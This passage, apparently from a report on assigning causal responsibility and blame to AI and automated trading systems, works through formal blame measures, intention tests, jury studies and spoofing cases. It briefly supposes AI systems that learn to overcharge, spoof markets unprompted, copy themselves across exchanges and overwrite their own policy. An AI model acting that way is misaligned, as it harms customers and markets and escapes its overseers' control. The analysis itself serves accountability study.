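If the alternative would not have reduced the risk, the degree is 0. If it would have cost no more, the fraction is 1. The number N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight as an excuse. The agent's degree is the highest result across all alternatives.

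Suppose a firm releases trading code without testing it, and the chance of a large loss is 0.30. Testing first would have lowered the chance to 0.05 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100.

- Reduction in risk: 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25
- Cost factor: (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.8
- Degree of blameworthiness: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

Suppose a second engineer could also have reviewed the code at a cost of 5, lowering the chance of a loss to 0.08. The firm's degree of blame then rises slightly, to 0.22 × 0.95 = 0.209, and the firm cannot reduce it by mentioning only the expensive precautions.

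Choosing N means judging how much cost should excuse. With N at 40, the degree for skipping the test falls to 0.125, and with N at 1,000 it rises to 0.245. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation, and it probably should, because the formula includes the chance of the loss but not its size. Someone who thinks cost is a poor excuse for risking a disaster has to choose a larger N.

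The degree of 0.20 describes the decision when the firm made it, so it doesn't depend on whether the loss happens. Once the loss has happened, people also want to know whether testing would have prevented it. If testing can remove failures but never create them, the chance that it would have prevented the loss is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 83%. A report that gives only one of these figures could make the firm look much better or worse.

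Surprisingly, the formula assigns no blame to an agent who is sure that the harm will happen anyway. If each assassin is certain that the other will shoot, neither can reduce the risk, so both have a degree of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result in their example of a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install regardless. They find it reasonable that he has no blame for the outcome if the army is certain to succeed, but add that nobody can really be certain of that.

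Beckers finds it unacceptable that two assassins could both escape responsibility in this way, and adds a second test. Even if two actions make the outcome equally likely, an agent is responsible for choosing the one more likely to make the agent a cause of it. Each assassin could have avoided being a cause by not shooting, so both are responsible.

This second test applies only when the first gives a tie, and Beckers shows why with the example of a bomb. An assassin believes there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will switch on a circuit that sets off the bomb. If the assassin turns on his switch, the bomb is certain to explode. Because of the wiring, he has a 0.4 chance of being a cause of the explosion if he turns his switch on and a 0.6 chance if he leaves it off. Under Braham and van Hees's rule, agents should minimise the chance that they will cause the harm, which would excuse him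 for making the explosion certain.

Beckers calculates a degree of responsibility by adding the rise in the chance of the outcome to α times the rise in the chance of causing it. With α at 0.5, an assassin who is certain that the other assassin will shoot has a degree of 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An assassin who thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other will shoot has a degree of 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Beckers does not say what α should be, so somebody must also choose a number for this measure. Both accounts assume that every situation the agent considers has the same variables and possible values.

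### Testing for intention

A saboteur who released the same untested code to cause the loss would also have a degree of 0.20. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test for intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. By this test, the saboteur intended the loss, having no other reason to release the code, but the careless firm did not, because it would have released the code anyway.

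The rough test fails when either of two outcomes would be reason enough to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a lunch table and would gain equally from the deaths of Rufus and Sibella. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so the rough test implies that he intended neither death. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would leave him no reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. That set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

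The definition must also distinguish trying to affect an outcome from wanting the outcome that occurs. A surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon did not intend the death. An intended result must therefore be the one the agent most preferred among those it thought possible.

Whether a system counts as intending an outcome depends on the choice of variables, just as whether it counts as an agent does. One example is the program that learned to overcharge customers who did not check the market price. If the model has a variable for the customers' loss and makes profit depend on it, the program counts as intending the loss. If the model instead treats the loss and the profit as separate effects of overcharging, the program counts as intending the profit, and the loss is a side effect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner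 find the same ambiguity in a version of the trolley problem, where the answer depends on whether the model separates hitting a man from killing him.

Their definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that the judge knows its utilities, which is rarely true of software. The adaptation test is a practical substitute. The tester makes the outcome independent of the program's actions and sees whether the program's policy changes. This shows what the policy aims at, but not what the program took into account in a particular decision.

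### Whose beliefs count

All these calculations use probabilities, and a judge has to decide whose probabilities to use. Beckers uses the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice open, because the agent's beliefs may be unreasonable. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor too lazy to read the warnings may sincerely think a drug safe for a patient with a heart condition. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the person ought to have had.

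The choice can change the result greatly. Suppose the firm that skipped testing believed its code had a 0.06 chance of causing a loss without testing and a 0.05 chance with it. Its degree of blameworthiness would be 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 instead of 0.20. If the firm could easily have looked up how often untested code fails, the higher figure is the fair one, because otherwise a firm could lower its blame by avoiding information.

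B2C2's program contained no probabilities. A judge could try to infer some from its behaviour, but McGregor and colleagues' work shows that behaviour does not reveal beliefs unless the goal is also known. The Singapore court relied on what the programmer knew, which works when one person wrote a fixed rule, but less well for a trained system whose developers could not have predicted its individual decisions.

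Another option is to hold the system to a standard. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, do this for systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a program grades essays and sends the ones it is unsure about to a teacher. When it gives a wrong grade, they ask whether the teacher alone would have made the same mistake:

| Would the teacher alone have made the mistake? | Did the program ask the teacher? | Who is responsible |
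|---|---|---|
| No | No | The program and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | No | The program and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| Yes | Yes | The teacher |

In the second row, asking would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the program, reasoning that a responsible system should always consider that asking might help. This conflicts with the causal condition, and it would be clearer to call the failure to ask a breach of duty that did not cause the wrong grade. The third row is also doubtful, because a teacher who makes a mistake that any careful teacher would make has caused the wrong grade but may deserve no blame for it. The standard is still useful for deciding what a program should have checked. The people who set that standard, or failed to set it, may then also be to blame.

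### Moral understanding and sentience

A system could meet the conditions of control, causation and foresight without knowing that harm is wrong. List thinks that moral responsibility requires both free will and moral cognition, the ability to judge actions morally, and that great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack moral cognition. An AI system with free will would also need moral cognition to be morally responsible.

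In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies a similar standard from *Group Agency*, by List and the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. Dai accepts that a language model might represent complex moral judgements but doubts that it has enough control, because it can write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. This doubt applies less to a trading agent that can place the order itself.

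Dai also presents a more demanding view from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that an agent must have purposes of its own and that things must matter to it. A computer calculates a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone ran the same program to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. More computing power would not change this. Taylor's argument is plausible for a payroll program but less so for a system that keeps pursuing a goal in situations its users never considered. The system's goal may have come from people, but many human goals also come from other people.

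Taylor's view comes close to requiring sentience, because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a system that feels nothing. List treats consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. In principle, a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and another could have experiences but be unable to act. For moral responsibility, List adds a requirement of moral cognition but does not mention feeling. Sentience may matter more for punishment, since it is unclear what it would mean to punish something that cannot mind it.

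Beckers avoids these questions by using "responsible" in a weaker sense than "blameworthy", so a program could be responsible for a loss without deserving any blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree measures only avoidable risk, so a positive degree does not show that a program understood anything. If neither the program nor the people around it meet the conditions, there is a responsibility gap.

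### How people divide blame

People often blame AI systems anyway. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and a series of bank hacks that cost people money. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. In some versions the researchers swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking.

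| What happened | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|
| Human told AI to hack banks, and it did | 47 | 87 |
| Human told AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI told human to hack banks, and the human did | 57 | 87 |
| AI told human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

In every case but one, participants gave more blame to whoever chose the illegal means. In the exception, a human hacked banks on an AI's orders and got a blame rating of 87, against the AI's 57. An AI that carried out the same order from a human got only 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under instructions as less free to refuse. Choosing the goal as well as the means made almost no difference to the AI's rating.

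The way the system was described also affected the ratings. When the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the rating for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped safety testing also lowered that user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged. A lawyer could therefore make a user look less blameworthy by naming more components. However, these ratings were for short invented stories, and real jurors would hear evidence from both sides.

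American courts cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied who receives the blame that people would otherwise give the AI. In the study, 199 people in the US acted as jurors in two cases of accidental harm each. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

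Three participants began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but revised it very differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Revised: deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Revised: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Revised: victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

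In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This figure uses the second row as the baseline, on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault. With proportional growth as the baseline, as in the third row, the figure was 27%.

The participants' reasoning partly matched the philosophers' conditions. Among parties they thought had caused the harm by accident, those with more of a duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a participant described two parties in identical terms, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. People seem fairly consistent about who is more at fault, but much less consistent about how much more. The amounts still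 matter to the victim. Under a rule that deducts the victim's own share of fault from the compensation, the last revision in the table would cost someone with a $100,000 loss an extra $15,000.

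## When the variables change while the system runs

The firm that released untested trading code had a degree of blameworthiness of 0.20 because the calculation compared its decision with one alternative, testing first. Someone had to list those options, just as someone chose the variables in every causal model so far. If the list was incomplete, or the system has since changed so that the list no longer fits it, the verdict may be wrong even though every step of the calculation is correct.

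### Where the theories fix their variables

The adaptation test starts from a finite list of variables. Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable exactly one mechanism variable, so the model has one rule for each. A tester can change how sales respond to quotes, because that only requires changing a rule. But a second seller who appears halfway through the test has no variable in the model, so the tester has no rule to change.

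The accounts of blame by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Beckers fix the signature, which is the list of variables and the values each can take. An agent can be unsure which equations are true, but every model it considers must have the same signature. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume this "for ease of exposition" and Beckers "for simplicity". The accounts can therefore represent a firm's uncertainty about whether its code is faulty, but not about whether there is a precaution it has never heard of. Both also represent the agent's choice as one variable whose values are the available actions.

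The assumption does no harm when somebody has already thought of every possibility. A variable for a rival seller's price can have an extra value for "no rival", so one signature covers the market with and without a rival. A judge looking back can build such a model, but a tester who wrote the list before anyone expected a rival could not.

### Four ways the list fails

A system may find an action that nobody listed. Suppose the experimenting coin seller can quote 100, 102 or 104. It discovers that it can raise the market price, and with it what buyers will pay, by placing large buy orders and cancelling them seconds later. A tester who records only quotes and sales sees the program settle on 104 and earn more than the model predicts. In the model, nothing the program does affects the market price, so the tester may attribute the extra profit to luck.

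A new participant may also arrive. At a quote of 102, the seller earned an average of 3.2 per buyer. If a rival starts quoting 101, everyone who would have paid 102 buys from the rival, and the seller's average falls to zero. Quoting 100 would now earn 2 per buyer. The model could safely leave out rivals before one arrived, but sales at each quote now also depend on the rival's policy, which may itself adapt.

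The system's boundary moves when it gains tools or copies itself. Suppose the seller starts copies on three other exchanges, and all four programs read their rule from the same file. The model then needs four quotes, all set by one rule. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm varies one rule while holding the others fixed, which is impossible here because editing the file changes all four quotes. If the program also gains an email account, a model that contains only quotes leaves out its messages to buyers.

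Finally, a system may edit its own policy. Kenton and colleagues allow a rule to affect ordinary variables and other rules, but their first algorithm stops with an error if it finds an ordinary variable affecting a rule, as happens when a system edits itself. Suppose the experimenting seller can overwrite its own rule with "always quote 104". That action is both a decision and a change of policy, so the model can no longer separate decisions from changes of policy. Ordinary learning causes less trouble, because a tester can wait for the policy to settle and then treat it as fixed. If the tester waits until after the overwrite, the settled policy fails the adaptation test, although the program that chose it would have passed.

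### What an omitted option does to blame

Suppose the firm could also have released its code with an automatic cut-off that stops trading after a small loss. The cut-off would have reduced the chance of a large loss from 0.30 to 0.01 at an extra cost of 10. N, which sets how much cost counts as an excuse, is still 100.

| Alternative | Chance of a large loss | Reduction in risk | Extra cost | Cost factor | Degree of blameworthiness |
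|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Automatic cut-off | 0.01 | 0.29 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.261 |

The higher figure counts, so the firm's degree rises from 0.20 to 0.261 even though it did nothing different. If N stays the same, adding an option can raise the degree but never lower it. A shorter list of options therefore benefits the defendant, and a longer one benefits the claimant.

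Adding even a useless option can raise the degree, because N must be larger than the cost of any available action. If a claimant adds "rewrite the whole system" at a cost of 150, N must exceed 150. Setting N to 200 raises the cost factor for the cut-off to 0.95 and the degree to 0.276, although nobody thinks the firm should have rewritten the system. A judge should therefore decide which options were realistically available before choosing N.

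### Does failing to think of an option excuse?

Suppose the firm never thought of the cut-off. Beckers judges an agent by its own beliefs, so if the model includes only the actions the agent thought of, the cut-off cannot count against the firm. A firm that had thought of no precautions at all would then not be responsible for anything, which can't be right.

When an agent's beliefs are unreasonable, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace only its probabilities, but the same reasoning supports also replacing its signature with the one it ought to have had. If cut-offs were standard practice when the firm released its code, its degree is 0.261. If nobody had invented them yet, the firm could not have used one, and its degree stays at 0.20.

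A medical case shows when ignorance is a good excuse. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe how French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. A hospital that did the same after the link became known would not have this excuse.

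Failing to look for options can itself also be a fault. Suppose a consultant would have cost 2 and had an even chance of suggesting the cut-off. The firm would have adopted the cut-off if the consultant had suggested it, and otherwise released the code as before.

- Chance of a large loss after asking: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.155
- Reduction in risk: 0.30 − 0.155 = 0.145
- Expected extra cost: 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
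- Degree of blameworthiness for not asking: 0.145 × 0.93 = 0.135

The firm needed to know only that consultants sometimes find something useful, not what the consultant would suggest. The judge should not add this figure to the 0.261, because both concern the same loss.

Not thinking of an option therefore excuses a firm only if a reasonable search would not have found it. The firm's conduct is worse if it avoided searching so that it could plead ignorance later. The degree of blameworthiness does not reflect that motive, so the judge has to consider it separately.

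### Adding variables to a causal model

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are true of them. They therefore look for ways to criticise or defend a choice of variables, as opposing lawyers might need to do.

In one of their examples, a new variable forces a change in an old one. A homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A model of this only has to record whether he gave a solid push. Suppose the house also has an alarm that any push sets off. An ordinary push sets off the alarm without opening the door, so the variable now needs three values: no push, an ordinary push and a solid push. Similarly, when a rival seller arrives, "no sale" may have to be split into "bought nothing"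 and "bought from the rival".

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking what happens to a causal claim as the modeller adds variables. If the verdict eventually stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model. If it keeps alternating, a lawyer has good grounds to attack any one model in the series. They suspect that a new variable matters only if it creates a new causal path, and say the question needs fuller mathematical treatment.

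Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, showed that the verdict can alternate forever, even if the new variables leave all the relations between the old ones unchanged. A story about a bodyguard shows how:

1. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. In a model with only the antidote and the survival, the antidote is not a cause.
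2. Add an assassin who could have poisoned the coffee. Had he done so, survival would have depended on the antidote, which now counts as a cause.
3. Add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. It did not, so it is no longer a cause.
4. Add a second assassin, and the antidote is a cause again.

The proof uses the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows other variables to be set to values they did not actually have. Halpern's remedy is to consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so adding assassins no longer makes the antidote a cause. If the new variables normally behave as they did in the actual case, adding them can never turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, though it may still turn a cause into a non-cause.

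Halpern admits that this assumption about normality is strong, but thinks it is often reasonable because people tend to leave out variables that take their expected values. It is less reasonable for a system in changing surroundings, since nobody knows what is normal in the first week of a new exchange. The result also requires that adding variables leave every relation in the old model unchanged, and a rival seller changes how sales depend on quotes. The result therefore applies when a judge discovers a detail that was there all along, but not when the system has entered a different market.

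### Growing awareness

Karni and Vierø study how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. They build the list of possible states from the acts and consequences a person knows about. Each state specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts (releasing the code or testing first) and two consequences (a large loss or none), there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering the cut-off as a third act raises the number to 2³ = 8. Discovering a third consequence instead, such as a halt to all trading on the exchange, raises it to 3² = 9.

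Their rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative likelihood of the old possibilities the same. Suppose the firm gives its untested code a 0.30 chance of causing a large loss and a 0.70 chance of causing none. It then discovers that the code might halt the exchange, and gives this a chance of 0.10. The old probabilities shrink proportionally to 0.27 and 0.63, so their ratio is still 3 to 7. If the firm later rules out a halt, ordinary Bayesian updating returns the old probabilities to 0.30 and 0.70, which explains the name.

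A new act instead splits each old state according to what the act would lead to, and the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the old state. Learning about the cut-off therefore leaves the chances of 0.30 and 0.05 unchanged, as assumed in the blame calculation. But the rule does not determine the cut-off's 0.01.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that if the results of different acts are independent, the remaining probabilities follow once somebody supplies such a figure. But the results of releasing the same code with and without a cut-off are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the plain release has led to a large loss, and a judge asks whether the cut-off would have prevented it. If the two results are independent, the chance that it would have is 99%. If the cut-off fails only when the plain release would also lead to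 a large loss, the chance is 0.29 / 0.30, or about 97%. The gap is small here but would be larger for a less reliable safeguard.

A more serious difficulty is that a discovery can be a reason to revise old beliefs. If the firm learns that its code could halt an exchange, it may reasonably conclude that the code is worse than it thought, in which case the ratio of 3 to 7 should change. Valenzuela-Stookey extends the model so that discovering a new consequence can rule out states that once seemed possible. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses another objection, that somebody may reveal a possibility for strategic reasons. For example, a company that sells cut-offs has an incentive to warn customers about halts. The firm should then consider why the company warned it, as well as the content of the warning.

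People can also expect to discover something without knowing what it will be. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a catch-all event that covers whatever a person does not yet understand and splits into more specific events with each discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) model how expecting unknown consequences affects choices. A firm that gives "something we haven't thought of" a 5% chance has a reason to pay for general safeguards and to keep looking, even though it cannot calculate the effect of a particular precaution.

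The theory of growing awareness allows the acts, the consequences and the links between them to change. It holds fixed the person's attitude to known risks and the relative likelihoods of the possibilities they already knew about. It therefore fits a firm that learns of a new precaution better than a program that rewrites its own goal.

### Cartesian frames and factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe what an agent can do without permanently fixing its boundary. A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do and a column for each way the rest of the world could be. Each cell shows the result of that combination. The frame below treats the frozen coin seller and its manager, who sets the margin, as one agent.

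| | Buyer will pay up to 100 | Buyer will pay up to 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Quote 100 | Sale at 100 | Sale at 100 |
| Quote 102 | No sale | Sale at 102 |

This agent can ensure a sale by quoting 100. If the program alone is the agent, the manager's choice becomes part of the environment. The table then has four columns, one for each combination of margin and buyer, but only one row, because the frozen program can do only one thing. It can neither ensure nor prevent a sale.

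Gaining a tool adds rows, so a judge could draw up a frame for each month and compare what the system was able to ensure. The set of possible results stays fixed across these frames, so it must include from the start anything a new tool could bring about. Every row must also be able to occur with every column. If a copy of the program is trading in the same market, its quote cannot vary independently of the program's own, so the modeller cannot treat that quote as a separate part of the environment. Frames also cannot show whether something is an agent, because even a rock counts as an agent with one row.

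Garrabrant's finite factored sets go further and start from a finite set of outcomes rather than a list of variables. Any way of sorting these outcomes into groups counts as a variable. A factorisation is a set of these variables, called factors, such that choosing one group from each always leaves exactly one outcome. For example, four outcomes might be factored by quote (100 or 102) and by the buyer's limit (100 or 102).

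The factors determine the order of events. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. The quote's history contains only the quote. Whether there is a sale depends on the quote and the limit, so the sale's history contains both, and the quote comes before the sale.

This framework lets a modeller change the variables freely, but it is sensitive to new outcomes. Four outcomes have four factorisations. Three are pairs of two-way sortings, and the trivial one treats each outcome as its own group. Adding a fifth outcome leaves only the trivial one, because five is not a product of smaller whole numbers. To fit a surprising event into the old structure, the modeller has to work out what else could have happened and add complete combinations, such as a third quote with both limits, which gives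 six outcomes.

Garrabrant and colleagues later developed factored space models, which handle variables at different levels of detail. A firm's total profit, for example, is exactly the sum of its programs' profits. Such exact relations can make variables independent in ways that the arrows of an ordinary causal graph do not show. In a factored space model, two variables count as independent when they depend on separate factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that variables meet this definition exactly when they are statistically independent in every probability distribution that fits the factorisation. A judge could use such a model to describe a program and its firm together, but somebody still has to supply the underlying space and its factors.

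### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction asks whether a simple model is faithful to a more detailed system. The condition that Jørgensen and colleagues set for treating a group as one agent is of this kind. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, observes that existing causal frameworks give no guidance on choosing variables, and proposes a check that links a model to the system's full physical state. There are two ways to predict the state of the model after an action:

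1. Carry out the action in the real system, then translate the result into the model's variables.
2. Translate the system's current state into the model's variables, then apply the model's version of the action.

If the model is accurate, both give the same answer. The coin seller's old model fails this check when a rival arrives. On two days, the market price is 100, the program quotes 102 and the same buyer would pay 104, but on the second day a rival quotes 101. The old model describes both days identically, so it predicts a sale on both, but the program makes a sale only on the first.

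Cohen describes actions as changes to the system's state, so the causal graph itself can vary. In his example, a robot sets up dominoes and chooses which one to push. Pushing a different domino can reverse many of the causal arrows between them, so one graph cannot easily describe everything the robot might do. The state space and the list of basic actions remain fixed. The check can also show that a model is wrong without showing which variable is missing.

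### Agents that are part of their environment

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why these difficulties are hard to avoid. They contrast a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of its environment. The player acts on the game only through the controls, could in principle know all its rules, and stays the same whatever happens on the screen. A real agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of material, and can change itself.

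An agent smaller than the world cannot store a list of everything that might matter, so it will sometimes encounter options and participants it has left out. Its boundary can move because it has no fixed controls, and it can also treat its own policy as something to change. Better modelling can therefore reduce the four failures but probably not eliminate them.

Demski and Garrabrant let all of this vary, but they describe open problems and do not provide a test that a judge could apply. Their work is a good reason to distrust claims that a list of variables is complete. Incomplete lists can still be useful, since an incomplete model of a coin seller can predict tomorrow's sales.

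### Signs that a model is out of date

A model can make wrong predictions even when it has all the variables it needs. For example, buyers may have less money than before, in which case the old variables still work with new numbers. The judge should refit the model to recent data and check whether the errors disappear. Suppose 100 buyers see a quote of 102 each day, and the model predicts 80 sales. Over ten days, there are about 80 sales on five days and none on the other five. The refitted model predicts 40 sales a day, which is wrong every day. Something outside the model, such as a rival who trades only on some days, must explain why some days have sales and others have none.

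Other signs appear in the system's records or during testing:

| Sign | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same recorded situation and action keep leading to different results | A participant or condition is missing | What else differed between the occasions |
| Staff often record events as "other" or "none" | A variable needs more values | Whether these events have something in common |
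| Profit or losses rise although the listed actions stay the same | The system has found a new action | All orders, messages and file changes, not just the expected outputs |
| The system has new permissions, accounts or running processes | Its boundary has moved | What each one lets it do, and who approved it |
| Changing one rule also changes another | Copies or components share a rule | Which files and settings they have in common |
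| Two supposedly separate changes give different results when made in the opposite order | The model treats connected parts as independent | Whether one change affects how the other works |
| The system has written to the files that store its policy | It is editing itself | Each version of the policy and what prompted the change |
| A causal verdict keeps reversing as the modeller adds plausible variables | The model lacks a detail on which the verdict depends | Whether the added situations are normal for this system |

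The judge should compare the date of the first sign with the date of the harm. If the harm came first, a verdict based on the old list may still be sound. If the harm came later, the judge needs a new list and should repeat the adaptation test and the blame calculation. The new list may include an option that the system gained after the old list was written, but not a precaution that became available only after the harm.

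## Automated trading systems

A trading program leaves a time-stamped record of every order, and its owner can usually rerun it in a simulated market. This makes it easier to test for agency than most other systems. It is harder to decide how much of the surrounding software and staff to count as part of the system. The answer differs between a fixed rule, a program its owner retrains, and a trader built on a language model.

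### What adapts in each system

An execution program takes a customer's decision about what to buy, splits the order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until the customer has all the shares. Knight Capital's router worked this way. The goal "fill the customer's order" and the rule "send small orders until the count reaches the customer's total" both predict what such a router does on a normal day. The rule also predicts that the orders never stop if the count fails. The effects of the orders can't change the rule, so the router fails the adaptation test.

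Where an investigator draws the system's boundary affects what they find. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that another part of Knight's order system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. An investigator who tested only the router would find that it did what its code specified, and would miss that the order system as a whole had the information it needed and didn't use it.

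A firm might retrain a trading program every weekend on the week's results and reward it for profit. The program's policy is fixed from Monday to Friday and adapts only through the weekend training. The people who choose the reward, the data and the trading limits influence what it learns. During the week, the program may still trade less when prices swing widely, but this is not adaptation, because its policy already covers that situation. To test for adaptation, a tester has to change what the orders cause and see whether the policy changes after the next retraining.

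Trading systems built on large language models, programs trained to predict text, are newer. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), firms first automated the execution of human decisions and are now automating the decisions themselves.

Such a trader consists of a model, written instructions, tools for placing orders and often a file of notes on earlier trades. The model usually stays the same while it trades, but the notes change. If the trader records that large orders no longer move the price, reads this the next day and stops placing them, the model and notes together have adapted. Without the notes, the same model might keep placing large orders every day.

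The boundary may also extend beyond one firm. According to the survey, markets can work well even if individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. Traders that run the same model may make the same errors at the same time. An investigator who tests one firm's trader could then miss the cause of a price swing that twenty firms contributed to.

| System | What stays fixed | What can adapt | Whose decisions to examine |
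|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rule | The whole program | The staff who change its code | Programmers and whoever approves releases |
| Program retrained weekly | The policy, from Monday to Friday | The training process | Whoever chose the reward, data and limits |
| Language-model trader | Usually the model | The notes, and the behaviour that depends on them | The trading firm and the model's provider |

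### A spoofing example

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades against it. A trader who wants to sell might post a large order to buy, which makes demand look strong. If the price rises, the trader sells and cancels the large order.

Suppose that in a simulated market, a favourable price move is worth 1 and normally has a probability of 0.5. Posting and cancelling a large order raises the probability to 0.7 but costs 0.1, which covers fees and the risk that someone trades on the order before the trader can cancel it. A tester then changes the market so that other traders ignore such orders.

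| | Without the large order | With the large order |
|---|---|---|
| Other traders react to it | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Other traders ignore it | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |

Posting orders pays in the first market but not in the second. A system with a fixed rule keeps posting in the second market and makes 0.1 less per trade than it would without posting. An adaptive system stops once it learns that the orders no longer help.

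A smaller change would not be enough, because posting would still earn 0.55 if the probability fell only to 0.65. The system also needs time to learn, since the difference of 0.1 would reach twice its standard error only after about 200 trades with the large order and 200 without it.

If the system stops posting large orders when other traders ignore them, this is good evidence that it was posting them to move the price. A trader who posts a large order because it wants to buy has no such reason to stop, provided somebody is still willing to sell. The adaptation test can therefore substitute for the formal test of intention here.

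If a trading system keeps placing orders even when other traders ignore them, somebody may still have intended the orders to move the price. For example, a person may have written a spoofing rule into the program. The investigator then has to ask whether that person would have written the rule if other traders ignored such orders.

The engineers of a retrained program may have wanted only profit and never thought of spoofing. Training reinforced the large orders because they helped make a profit, so the policy aims at moving the price even though nobody at the firm had that aim. If the engineers keep running the program after seeing the test result, however, they do so knowing what the orders are for.

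### Reading intent from a program's design

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) is a US Seventh Circuit appeal decision about a spoofing program with fixed rules. Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round of copper trading, his software offered five contracts at 32755 in the exchange's price units, which was above the market price. It then posted large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and the five contracts sold. Next, the software pushed the price down by posting orders to sell 184 contracts, and bought five contracts at 32750. All this took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating the process tens of thousands of times.

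The programs' designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". They cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

1. A set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds.
2. Somebody had traded on part of a large order.
3. The small order was complete.

The trading records fitted this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders but 0.08% of the large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

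Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished his intent from theirs. The court replied that a trader may cancel a lawful order because of something that happens later, whereas Coscia never intended anyone to fill his large orders. His programs also cancelled orders when certain conditions arose. But the condition for cancelling a lawful order may never arise, while one of his conditions was the passage of time, so the software was certain to cancel any large order that nobody filled within moments.

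The programs would have kept posting decoys even if other traders had started to ignore them. Coscia, however, had adapted to what he saw in the market. He testified that he had watched the screen, noticed more trading when orders on one side of the market were larger than on the other, and then had a program made to create such markets. The jury attributed the intent to him and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

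The legal question, unlike the one in the worked example, is whether the trader intended to cancel the orders. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the market moved. A system that posts large orders to influence the price but is willing to trade on them would count as a price manipulator in the simulated market but would not meet the statute's definition of spoofing. A tester can check for intent to cancel separately by simulating traders who try to fill the large orders and seeing whether the system withdraws them.

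### Spoofing that nobody planned

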